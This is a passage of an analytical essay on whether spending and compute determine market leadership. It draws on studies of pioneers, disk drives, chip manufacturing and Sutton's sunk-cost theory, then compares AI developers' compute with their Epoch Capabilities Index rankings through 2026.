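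Chandy and Tellis suggest that large companies became more innovative after the war partly because they split into units that could compete with each other. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, had two divisions develop quartz watches separately, and it sold the first quartz watch in 1969. Igami modeled a similar split of the disk drive incumbents. A company can escape some of the replacement effect if the people who would launch the new product aren't responsible for the old product's profits.

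Selling a product first is also a poor guide to who will lead later. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used books and magazines from the time to trace 50 product categories, and identified the first firm to sell in 36 of them. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed and only 11% still led their market. Their average market share in 1990 was 10%, counting the failures as zero. The firms that led once sales had started to grow did much better. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, but only 8% had failed and more than half still led their market.

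Some of these latecomers were rich companies. IBM entered personal computers in 1981, six years after a small firm called MITS, and Coca-Cola launched Diet Coke thirty years after the first diet cola. Golder and Tellis mention one possible reason, that the firm willing to pay for large-scale production tends to lead, whether or not it was first. But they didn't measure wealth, and smaller firms also won in their sample. Haloid, later renamed Xerox, became the market leader in office copiers after launching its own in 1959, when it faced about 30 manufacturers, including the far larger 3M and Eastman Kodak.

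*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tested the popular belief that newcomers defeat large firms with crude, cheap products that gradually improve, as Christensen described in disk drives. It covered 36 technologies in seven markets and defined a "lower attack" as a new technology starting out worse than the dominant one on the main measure of performance, such as resolution for computer monitors. Entrants with a lower attack caused only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one on performance, and 25% of the cases in which a firm using a new technology overtook the largest firm using the most popular one. Technologies that began with a lower attack weren't cheaper than the ones they challenged.

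The remaining 92% and 75% are not all victories for incumbents, since an entrant can arrive with a technology that is better from the start. Sood and Tellis's finding that incumbents were significantly more likely than entrants to cause a disruption is stronger evidence that incumbents had an advantage. The firm that introduced a technology often wasn't the one that profited from it. Optel launched liquid-crystal displays, for example, but Samsung overtook the established firms and led the market.

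### NASA's commercial crew programme

The studies so far use size or incumbency in place of money, but NASA published the dollar amounts when it hired two companies for the same job in September 2014. Boeing and SpaceX were to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. Each company had to finish and certify a capsule, fly a crewed test and then fly up to six regular missions. Boeing had revenue of about $91 billion that year and was the station's main contractor. SpaceX was twelve years old and had never flown a person.

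SpaceX launched its first two astronauts on 30 May 2020, four years before Boeing launched its first two on 5 June 2024. After thruster failures and helium leaks on the way up, NASA had Boeing's capsule return empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. By then Boeing had recorded about $2 billion of losses on the programme, so the gap in spending was probably wider than the gap between the companies' contracts.

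The two budgets depended partly on the companies' abilities. Each company had named its own price, and SpaceX could ask for less because its capsule had been carrying cargo to the station since 2012. SpaceX was closer to being the incumbent in capsules. Luck played a part too. One of SpaceX's capsules exploded in a ground test in April 2019. That December, Boeing's uncrewed test flight failed to reach the station, and the company had to repeat it in 2022.

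A single upset is also weak evidence about how much money matters in general. If the chance of winning is proportional to spending (*r* = 1), the contest function gives SpaceX a 38% chance, equal to its share of the 2014 awards. At *r* = 2 its chance would still be 28%, so its win is compatible with a strong advantage for the richer side.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

People retell the commercial crew story because the smaller company won. If Boeing had flown first, few would cite the programme as evidence that money wins. The disk drive industry similarly became a standard example because so many of its leading firms lost their position. Chandy and Tellis complain that the evidence against incumbents came mainly from case studies of single, specialised products, such as medical imaging machines and office telephone exchanges, and that the few broader studies chose their cases for convenience.

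The choice of cases can greatly affect how often pioneers appear to keep their lead. Golder and Tellis applied the same definitions and methods to three separate samples. Pioneers still led in 6% of 17 recent consumer categories, 8% of 12 categories taken from a list of long-lasting brands, and 29% of seven categories they picked because the pioneer was famous. The samples are small (29% is two out of seven), but anyone who had looked only at the famous pioneers would have thought being first was several times more valuable than the other two samples suggest.

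Historical evidence can also be biased toward the winners. Earlier surveys put pioneers' average market share at around 30%, partly because they covered only firms that had survived. They also relied on companies' own accounts of their history, and in one widely used database 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. People can also misremember which firms were dominant. In the mid-1960s, the magazine *Financial World* described the restaurant company Howard Johnson's as the biggest highway chain in the world and a pioneer of franchising. Most people today would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

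Sood and Tellis reduced selection bias by including every competing technology in their seven markets, whether or not it had disrupted anything. Igami's data also include manufacturers that failed and firms that announced a disk drive but never shipped it. But these researchers still chose which industries to study, so their evidence is much better for understanding how racing worked in particular markets than for estimating how often rich firms win overall.

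### Does AI resemble disk drives?

The comparison depends mostly on how much a trailing firm gains by winning. Computer makers bought drives mainly on price and capacity, so the firm that reached the highest density could take a lot of business from its rivals. A trailing firm therefore had more to gain than the leader from the same invention, because the leader's new drives would partly replace its own sales. This replacement effect is the simplest explanation of Lerner's result.

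Frontier AI resembles the disk drive industry in some ways. Many business customers can switch models fairly easily, so a developer that takes the lead can win customers from the previous leader. Product cycles are short in both industries. By 2003 a disk drive stayed current for only six to nine months, and the first firm to reach a new capacity typically had a slim lead. Record scores in AI have changed hands or risen even more often. If disk drives are a good guide, the developers just behind the leader should be the most dangerous challengers, and a developer that falls far behind may stop trying to lead.

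Cannibalisation should matter less in AI than it did in disk drives. An incumbent could keep earning money from 5.25-inch drives for years after smaller ones appeared, while an AI model loses much of its value within months. An AI developer also sells its new model to the same customers through the same service, so it doesn't have to build a separate business. The disk drive incumbents more closely resemble companies with a large, older business that AI could displace.

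Lerner's exceptions may also apply to AI. Companies that build models mainly for their own products resemble the computer makers that built their own drives, so falling behind should give them less incentive to innovate than it gives developers that depend on selling access to their models. This is an inference from one industry, and nobody has yet tested it on AI developers. Fast growth in demand also narrows the difference in incentives between leader and follower, because a leader with a better model can win new customers as well as keep its old ones.

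The disk drive entrants were not necessarily poor. Igami estimates that each had to spend more than twice as much as an incumbent to get started, and investors funded many of them through venture capital and share sales. OpenAI and Anthropic were also entrants that raised enormous sums. The disk drive industry shows that a well-funded newcomer can beat a well-funded established company, but not that a developer with little money can beat one with a lot.

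The biggest difference between disk drives and AI is how spending affects the quality of the product. Christensen notes that drive makers had reasonable access to the same component improvements, which produced most gains in capacity within a generation. A small firm could buy the latest recording heads and build drives as good as a large firm's, but fewer of them. A small AI developer can buy the same chips as a large one, but having fewer may make its model worse.

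## When does heavy spending keep an industry's leaders in place?

The economist John Sutton studied industries where spending more makes a product better, or at least makes buyers think so. Most theories of competition predict that more firms will enter as a market grows. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, Sutton (2007) asked why some very large markets still have only a few leaders. His explanation is based on sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient plant. Firms choose others, such as spending on research or advertising, which Sutton called endogenous.

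### Why a growing market can keep the same few leaders

When the technology fixes each firm's sunk cost, a larger market supports more firms. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, sets out the algebra. If customers spend *S* in total and *N* identical firms compete, each earns *S*/*N*² before paying its sunk cost *F*. Firms enter until that profit just covers the cost, so *N* = √(*S*/*F*). With a sunk cost of 1, a market of 16 supports four firms and a market of 1,600 supports forty.

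Now suppose that firms can also pay to raise quality, and that buyers choose the product with the most quality for its price. A number *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly improvement becomes expensive: doubling an already high quality multiplies its cost by about 2^*γ*. In a large market, the number of firms settles where

(*N* − 1)² / *N* = *γ* / 2

The formula no longer includes market size. At *γ* = 5, a firm must spend 32 times as much to double its quality, and the market has room for four firms. Raising *γ* to 10 increases that multiple to about a thousand, but the market still has room for only six.

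In the four-firm case, each firm takes a quarter of sales and earns 6.25% of the market's total revenue before paying for research. A firm that made its product 10% better than the others would raise that profit by 46% and cut each rival's by 13%. All four therefore keep improving their products until the next improvement would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when each spends about 22% of its revenue on research. If the market grows tenfold, the same improvement is worth ten times as much, so each firm spends ten times as much on research and the same four firms remain in the market.

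A firm whose product is less than two-thirds as good as those of three equal rivals makes no sales, because no price that covers its production costs will attract a buyer. The four survivors all choose the same quality, so the model predicts how many firms will lead but not which one will be ahead.

### The floor under concentration

Industries don't all follow one model, so Sutton (1995), in *One smart agent*, looked for a result that would hold in many of them. He assumed only that surviving firms cover their costs and that someone will fill any profitable gap in the market. These assumptions rule out some outcomes but still allow more than one.

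Suppose a market is split among a hundred small firms that do little research, and one firm could win at least 10% of all sales by spending twenty times as much on research as any of them, however many small rivals remained. Those sales would repay the research only if the market were large enough. Once it was, some firm would sooner or later spend the money, and the hundred-way split would end. Market growth therefore can't push the leading firm's share below a certain minimum.

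The floor on market concentration depends on how much demand a firm can win by outspending its rivals, which Sutton called alpha. Vahaly's review of Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* explains that when alpha is low, enough low-spending rivals can dilute a big spender's profit indefinitely. Alpha is low if research does little to attract buyers, or if the industry consists of many separate products, as when a better heart drug doesn't take patients from a cancer drug. *Technological concentrations* (2000), a critical review of the same book in Times Higher Education, notes that drug companies count as low-alpha despite their heavy research spending.

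The reviewers' main complaint is that alpha can't be measured directly. Sutton instead uses the share of an industry's sales that comes from its largest product category. According to *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008), this implies that, among industries that spend heavily on research, those with a larger dominant category should be more concentrated. The test depends on where one draws the industry's boundaries, and the reviewers argue that Sutton's boundaries sometimes separate products that share a technology.

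Colour film is Sutton's example of a high-alpha industry. *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2022) describes the film as a sheet of plastic coated with as many as 24 layers of chemicals. According to Shih's account in PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018), only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the expertise and scale to challenge Kodak seriously.

Supermarkets allow a cleaner test because the same industry operates in many places of different sizes. In *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, Ellickson compared 51 regional markets covering nearly all of the United States. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each, regardless of market size. Larger markets had more firms, but the extra ones ran low-quality stores. Supermarkets compete on variety, which requires more land and better distribution. Barber shops and beauty salons have few ways to compete by spending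 more, and Ellickson found that their minimum level of concentration falls towards zero as the market grows.

The evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. In small Chilean towns, Román found that most kinds of shop became less concentrated as the market grew, while supermarkets did not in some versions of the test. A study of Brazilian manufacturing that Román cites found no sign of endogenous sunk costs. High sunk costs alone also don't guarantee concentration. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* found that, among 31 chemicals whose buyers can't tell one maker's product from another's, those with higher sunk costs had more producers, plausibly because firms that had already paid were reluctant to leave.

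Early cinema shows how a firm can fall out of the leading group without shrinking. European companies supplied up to 60% of the films released in the United States in the 1900s. As the American market grew, some companies there began making much more expensive films. Bakker (2003), in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, found that the total length of European film released in the US was the same in 1919 as in 1914, but the European share had fallen from about 20% to about 5%. Eight companies came to dominate the international business. The European share had started falling around 1910, before the First World War, which is the main rival explanation. Bakker's data are incomplete, and the paper concludes only that rising sunk costs explain the decline better than the alternatives.

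### Disk drives: a closed group with a changing order

After decades of turnover, new firms had almost stopped entering the disk drive industry by 1996. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) traces how the dozen global manufacturers of that time became three over the next twenty years. By the usual measure, the industry was about as concentrated in 1985 as one with twelve equal-sized firms, and in 2013 as one with fewer than three.

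The firms inside the group kept changing places. An earlier presentation of the same work, Igami and Uetake (2015), lists each merger with the market shares before and after it. Quantum's share fell from about 21% in 1994 to 14% in 2001, when Maxtor bought it. The combined company's share fell from 27% to 8% by 2006, when Seagate bought it. In 2002 Hitachi, with less than 4% of the market, bought IBM's disk drive business, which had nearly 14%. Market share is an imperfect guide to who has the best product, but it's hard to see a stable order in these figures.

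Computer makers helped keep the ranking of disk-drive makers unstable, because they bought from several suppliers at once and could move orders between them. "Compaq, HP, nobody cared who makes their disk drives," a former Seagate executive told Igami and Uetake. Even buying a rival didn't secure its customers. Across fourteen mergers, the merging firms' combined market share fell on average from 23.9% to 21.6%.

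Sutton's mechanism only partly explains why the group shrank. Manufacturers had to re-equip every few quarters to keep up, which favoured firms that could afford it. But Igami and Uetake also model the industry as a mature one that will eventually end, and find that mergers become more attractive as that end approaches. Some firms probably sold because the industry's prospects looked poor, rather than because they had lost a spending race.

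### Leading-edge chips: Intel stays in the group but loses the lead

Chip manufacturing is a stronger case of escalation, because demand kept growing while manufacturers dropped out. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and is named after a length in nanometres that no longer matches any part of the chip. The table covers logic chips, such as processors. The counts before 2014 are approximate because several companies developed processes jointly.

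| Generation | First volume production | Companies at the leading edge |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | About 25 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | About 18 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | About 14 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | About 10 |
| 32/28 nm | 2009 | About 7 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm | 2018 | TSMC, Samsung and Intel (which called its version 10 nm) |
| 5 nm | 2020 | TSMC and Samsung, then Intel in 2023 |
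| 2 nm | 2025 | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |

Intel's 45 nm plant in Arizona cost about $3 billion when it opened in 2007. In 2024 TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, put the cost of its first three Arizona plants at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because it didn't expect enough sales to justify the cost, although its owner, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, could have paid for it.

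Intel had led the industry for decades. From 2015 to 2018 it spent about $44 billion on plant and equipment, compared with about $40 billion at TSMC. Its research budget was about five times TSMC's, though much of that went on designing chips, which TSMC doesn't do. In 2012 Intel had also invested about $4 billion in ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which was more than TSMC and Samsung invested together. It did so partly to speed up the development of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light.

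Intel lost its lead in chip manufacturing despite heavy spending. It planned its 10 nm process for 2016 and tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step. Too many chips were faulty, and volume production didn't begin until 2019. TSMC reached a similar density in two smaller steps, in 2017 and 2018. TSMC also began using extreme ultraviolet machines in volume in 2019, four years before Intel did.

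TSMC made chips for Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and many others, so it could spread the cost of each generation over more customers and learn from more production than Intel, which made chips almost entirely for itself. TSMC's lead then brought in more money, and in 2021 it spent $30 billion on plant and equipment, about 50% more than Intel. Because much of that money resulted from the lead, someone who compared only the 2021 budgets could easily conclude by mistake that money had bought it.

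Intel's wealth kept it among the makers of the most advanced chips. It survived three years of delay that would have forced out a smaller manufacturer, and by late 2025 it was producing chips on a process it counted as 2 nm class. But by then it needed help. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in 2025. That July, Intel warned that it might abandon its next-generation process if it couldn't find a large outside customer.

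### Staying in the group and leading it

The disk drive and chip industries both suggest that spending can decide which firms stay among the leaders without deciding their order. Rising spending drives out smaller firms and tends to make the survivors' budgets similar, because each has to match the others. Once budgets are close, technical choices, customers and luck matter more. As in the contest function, money could still decide the order if one leader had several times the budget of the others.

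### Four conditions to check

An industry's leaders are most likely to stay in place when the minimum spending needed to compete keeps rising, know-how spreads slowly, new generations of technology build on old ones, and customers seldom switch.

| Condition | How to check it | Colour film, to about 2000 | Disk drives, 1996–2015 | Leading-edge chips, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising minimum outlay | Does the cost of competing grow at least as fast as industry sales? | Probably | Partly | Yes |
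| Slow spread of know-how | Does an outsider take longer than one product generation to match the leader? | Yes | Partly: firms could buy rivals' engineers | Yes |
| Compatible generations | Did most leaders of the last generation also lead this one? | Yes, until digital | Mostly | Mostly, though fewer each time |
| Customers who seldom switch | Do most buyers stay with one supplier through a change of generation? | Partly | No | Partly: moving a chip design takes time and money |

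How well high costs protect an industry's leaders depends on the size of the market, since rising costs are no barrier if sales rise faster. Between 2007 and 2024, the cost of a leading-edge chip plant grew about sevenfold while worldwide chip sales grew about two and a half times, so fewer companies had enough orders to fill one. China's SMIC made 7 nm-class chips in 2022, four years after TSMC, which by then was two generations ahead.

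A high minimum outlay and know-how that spreads slowly mainly keep outsiders from joining the leading group. Loyal customers do more to protect a firm's position within that group, though they can protect its income without protecting its technical lead. PC makers kept buying Intel's processors throughout its delays, partly because switching to chips of a different design would have required software changes. Those sales paid for Intel's attempt to catch up.

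A new generation of technology that is incompatible with the last can undo the other three conditions at once. In the 1980s Kodak accounted for about 2% of all industrial research in the United States, and in the mid-2000s it still sold more digital cameras there than any other company. But its skill in coating film was of little use in making electronic cameras, which many other companies could also produce. Worldwide film sales peaked in 2001 and were soon falling by 20% or 30% a year.

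## Have the AI developers with the most compute had the best models?

Epoch AI estimates both how much compute the largest AI developers use and how capable their models are, whereas historians of film and disk drives rarely know what each competitor spent. The table covers the five developers that Epoch believes have the most compute. It lists the compute each used in December 2025 and its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index then and at the end of August 2026. Epoch gives a 90% range for each compute figure. All the scores come from data that Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026, so they share one scale.

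| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
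| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

At the end of 2025, ranking the developers by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by compute, with only Meta and SpaceXAI out of place. By August 2026, Anthropic had moved from third to first.

### How good are the compute figures?

OpenAI's figure is one of the better estimates. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

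Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure. Epoch bases its estimate on 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had a reason to make a rival look short of compute, so Epoch allows a wider margin of error. But two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it also rented Google and Nvidia chips, so a total of over a million is plausible.

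The estimated range for Google DeepMind's compute is so wide that the company could easily have had more than OpenAI. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, the chance that OpenAI had more is only about 60%.

### The rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* developers it equals

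1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With five developers, the denominator in the rank correlation formula is 5 × 24 = 120. In December 2025, Meta was fourth in compute and fifth in score, and SpaceXAI was fifth in compute and fourth in score. The other three developers had the same rank in both, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. In August 2026, Anthropic was third in compute and first in score, a squared difference of 4. The other four developers' ranks each differed by one place, so the sum is 8 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6.

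Five developers are too few for a correlation to show much. If their order were random, the correlation would be at least 0.9 about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders) and at least 0.6 about 17% of the time. The December figure is therefore weak evidence that compute matters, and the August figure is hardly evidence at all.

The correlations also change if close compute rankings are reversed. If Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, the correlations fall to 0.8 and 0.5. If SpaceXAI had more than Meta, they rise to 1.0 and 0.7.

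The drop in correlation between the two dates depends heavily on Fable 5's narrow lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, and the two models have swapped places more than once. Epoch AI's ranking had Fable 5 one point ahead in June 2026, according to the news site ProPakistani, but another Epoch AI snapshot from that summer had it 0.3 points behind. If GPT-5.5 Pro were in first place, the August correlation would be 0.8.

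Customers couldn't always use Fable 5 either. Louie reports in *TAI #209* that Anthropic switched it off for everyone on 12 June, three days after its release, because a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from using it. Without Fable 5, Anthropic's best score in August would have been Claude Opus 5's 161.6, a tenth of a point behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

Finally, the August scores are eight months newer than the compute figures, and Anthropic had added a lot of compute by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic had passed Google DeepMind in compute by August, the correlation would again be 0.8. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that compute had started to matter less.

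### Developers outside the table

A larger problem is that the table includes only the developers with the most compute. In August 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, scored 157.3 with Kimi K3, slightly above the best models from Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. Alibaba scored 156.4, and DeepSeek's 155.18 was just above Meta's 155.16.

If each of these three companies had less compute than SpaceXAI, as Epoch's choice of the top five implies, adding them to the table gives a correlation between 0.67 and 0.76 for December 2025 and between 0.33 and 0.52 for August 2026, depending on how the three rank among themselves in compute. The correlation across the whole industry is probably stronger than among these eight, because the three were picked for their high scores. A fair sample would also include the many small developers with weak models, such as the French company Mistral, whose best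 score was 142.5.

### Are the gaps the right size?

Rankings don't show how far apart the developers are. The table below compares the lag formula's predictions with the actual gaps in score, converted to months at 14 points a year. The predictions use effective compute growth of 12-fold to 40-fold a year.

| Developer | Predicted lag behind OpenAI | Actual, December 2025 | Actual, August 2026 |
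|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Under 1 month | 1.7 months | 3.9 months |
| Anthropic | 1–2 months | 4.4 months | 0.7 months ahead |
| Meta | 2–3 months | 19 months | 5.6 months |
| SpaceXAI | 3–5 months | 7.0 months | 4.8 months |

Apart from Anthropic in August, the developers were at least as far behind OpenAI as their compute implied, and usually further. Release dates explain some of this. SpaceXAI's best score in December 2025 came from Grok 4, which was already five months old. The smaller gaps are also within the error on a single score. But Meta had 57% of OpenAI's compute, and its best model was about as capable as those OpenAI had been selling 19 months earlier, a gap far outside that error.

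### Anthropic's smaller budget

Anthropic took first place twice in 2024, when its cloud bill for the year was $2.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.8 billion. In 2025 the bills were $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. Anthropic therefore spent 37% as much as OpenAI in the first year and 42% as much in the second. (Epoch's May 2026 newsletter put both years at just over 40%.)

The gap in computing capacity was narrower. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several reasons why the two measures differ. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for only a few months of it. It also uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which can be cheaper than Nvidia's.

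Both measures include the compute that serves customers, so neither is quite right. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, so it spent around $8 billion on research compute. Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research, or $4.1 billion, which is about half of what OpenAI spent.

Anthropic's compute spending has since risen relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grows at a steady rate through the year, it comes to roughly $8 billion, $10 billion and $14 billion in the first three quarters. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion, $6 billion and nearly $10 billion in those quarters, or 38%, 58% and about 70% of OpenAI's spending. These percentages could be off by a lot because the quarterly OpenAI figures are estimated from an annual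 plan, but the upward trend is clear. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal.

Anthropic did most of the research behind Fable 5 while its budget was well under half of OpenAI's, so its lead in June is an example of a developer with less money having the best model. Its lead in November is a weaker example, because by then its budget was much closer to OpenAI's.

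### Who held the top place, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No model since has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders, and the last was Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The 16 before Fable 5 led for a median of 48 days.

Epoch AI also found 17 new leaders and a seven-week median, but it used an earlier snapshot in which Fable 5 never reached first place. Its 17 must therefore include a model that no longer appears as a leader in the September data.

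These numbers make the race look more open than it was. A reader of The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* would learn that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times. But in eight of the 17 cases OpenAI replaced one of its own models. Counting companies instead of models gives nine changes:

| Company in first place | From | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
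| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
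| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI held first place for 1,020 (86%) of the 1,183 days before Fable 5's release. Anthropic held it for 10% and Google DeepMind for 3%. Even excluding GPT-4's first year, OpenAI's share is 80%.

Five of OpenAI's leading models were "Pro" versions, which use much more compute to answer each question. Leaving them out doesn't change which company is first on any date in the table, so OpenAI didn't stay ahead just by selling a more expensive product than its rivals. Its lead without them was sometimes very small, though. In December 2025 the ordinary GPT-5.2 was only a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro.

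Many of the other margins were small too. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty on GPT-4's score was more than ten times that. Epoch notes that several stays at the top would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Nobody knows whether OpenAI had the most compute throughout, so the 86% can't establish that the developer with the most compute usually leads. At the end of 2023, near the end of GPT-4's long stay in first place, OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Its capacity then grew 17-fold in two years, helped by the customers and investors that its early lead had attracted. TSMC's lead in chip manufacturing likewise brought in some of its money.

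### The newest scores

The lead has changed companies at least twice since the September snapshot. OpenAI regained it in early September with GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, called Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. If so, OpenAI may have regained the lead because of new compute.

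Anthropic then set a record of 174 in November with Claude Fable 5.2, *The Epoch Brief* reported (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some of the apparent eight-point jump since Astra's launch may come from refitting the index. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

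Other tests don't settle which of them is better. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its rival index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks it first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, but rates it weak at software engineering. Each of these rankings has Anthropic or OpenAI first. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than either at the end of 2025, but it has not led Epoch's index since December of that year.

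### What the contest function predicts

The five developers used 6.13 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, of which OpenAI used 1.74 million. If a developer's chance of leading is proportional to its compute (*r* = 1 in the contest function), OpenAI's chance is 28%. This rises to 36% if the chance is proportional to the square of compute (*r* = 2).

| Developer | Chance at *r* = 1 | Chance at *r* = 2 | Actual share of days, March 2023 to June 2026 |
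|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 36% | 86% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 30% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| Meta | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 5% | 0% |

OpenAI's chance is less certain than the table suggests because the compute estimates have error. At *r* = 1, its chance would be 19% if its compute were at the bottom of its estimated range and Google DeepMind's were at the top, and 36% if the reverse were true. No plausible error in the estimates would bring it near 86%.

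Raising *r* doesn't fix the prediction. OpenAI had only 10% more compute than Google DeepMind, so *r* would have to be about 19 for OpenAI to lead 86% of the time. At that value, a developer with twice a rival's compute would be favored over that rival by about 500,000 to 1, and Anthropic would almost never have led.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the contest function, because it uses compute shares from the end of 2025 for a period that began in early 2023 and ignores that a lead carries over. OpenAI's 1,020 days in the lead came in a few long spells. Still, OpenAI set 12 of the 17 new records after GPT-4, though its share of compute would predict about five. Something other than the amount of compute, such as better methods or more frequent releases, probably explains much of the difference.

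### Comparing single training runs

Comparing the compute used to train particular models, rather than companies' total compute, also tests the claim. The most striking pair is Grok 4 and GPT-5, which SpaceXAI and OpenAI released a month apart in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. By these estimates, Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute, yet it scored 146.9 and GPT-5 scored 150.0.

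If the two companies' methods had been equally good, Grok 4 would have been six to ten months ahead according to the lag formula, but it was almost three months behind. However, Epoch labels both compute estimates as speculative, and the difference in compute would disappear if they were wrong by a combined factor of about eight. Neither company has published the real figures.

Epoch has better evidence for open-weight models, and their scores are also only loosely linked to the compute used in a single training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's model scored 140.7, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released four months later, scored 146.5. Qwen3-235B scored 139.6 in April 2025, and a version that worked through problems at length scored 144.8 in July. Epoch lists the same training compute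 for both versions, so Alibaba gained about five points in three months from changes that used too little compute to alter the estimate.

Grok 4 compares even worse with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than seven months later, in January 2026, and scored 148.2 with about an 86th of the estimated compute. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, they would explain a factor of only about three and a half over that time. Either Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is much too high, or SpaceXAI got far less out of its compute than Moonshot did.

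Meta's best model of 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-5 and about half as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. Meta had over half as much compute as OpenAI by the end of that year, but it hadn't yet released a model that used much of it.

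## Why have some richly funded AI developers lagged?

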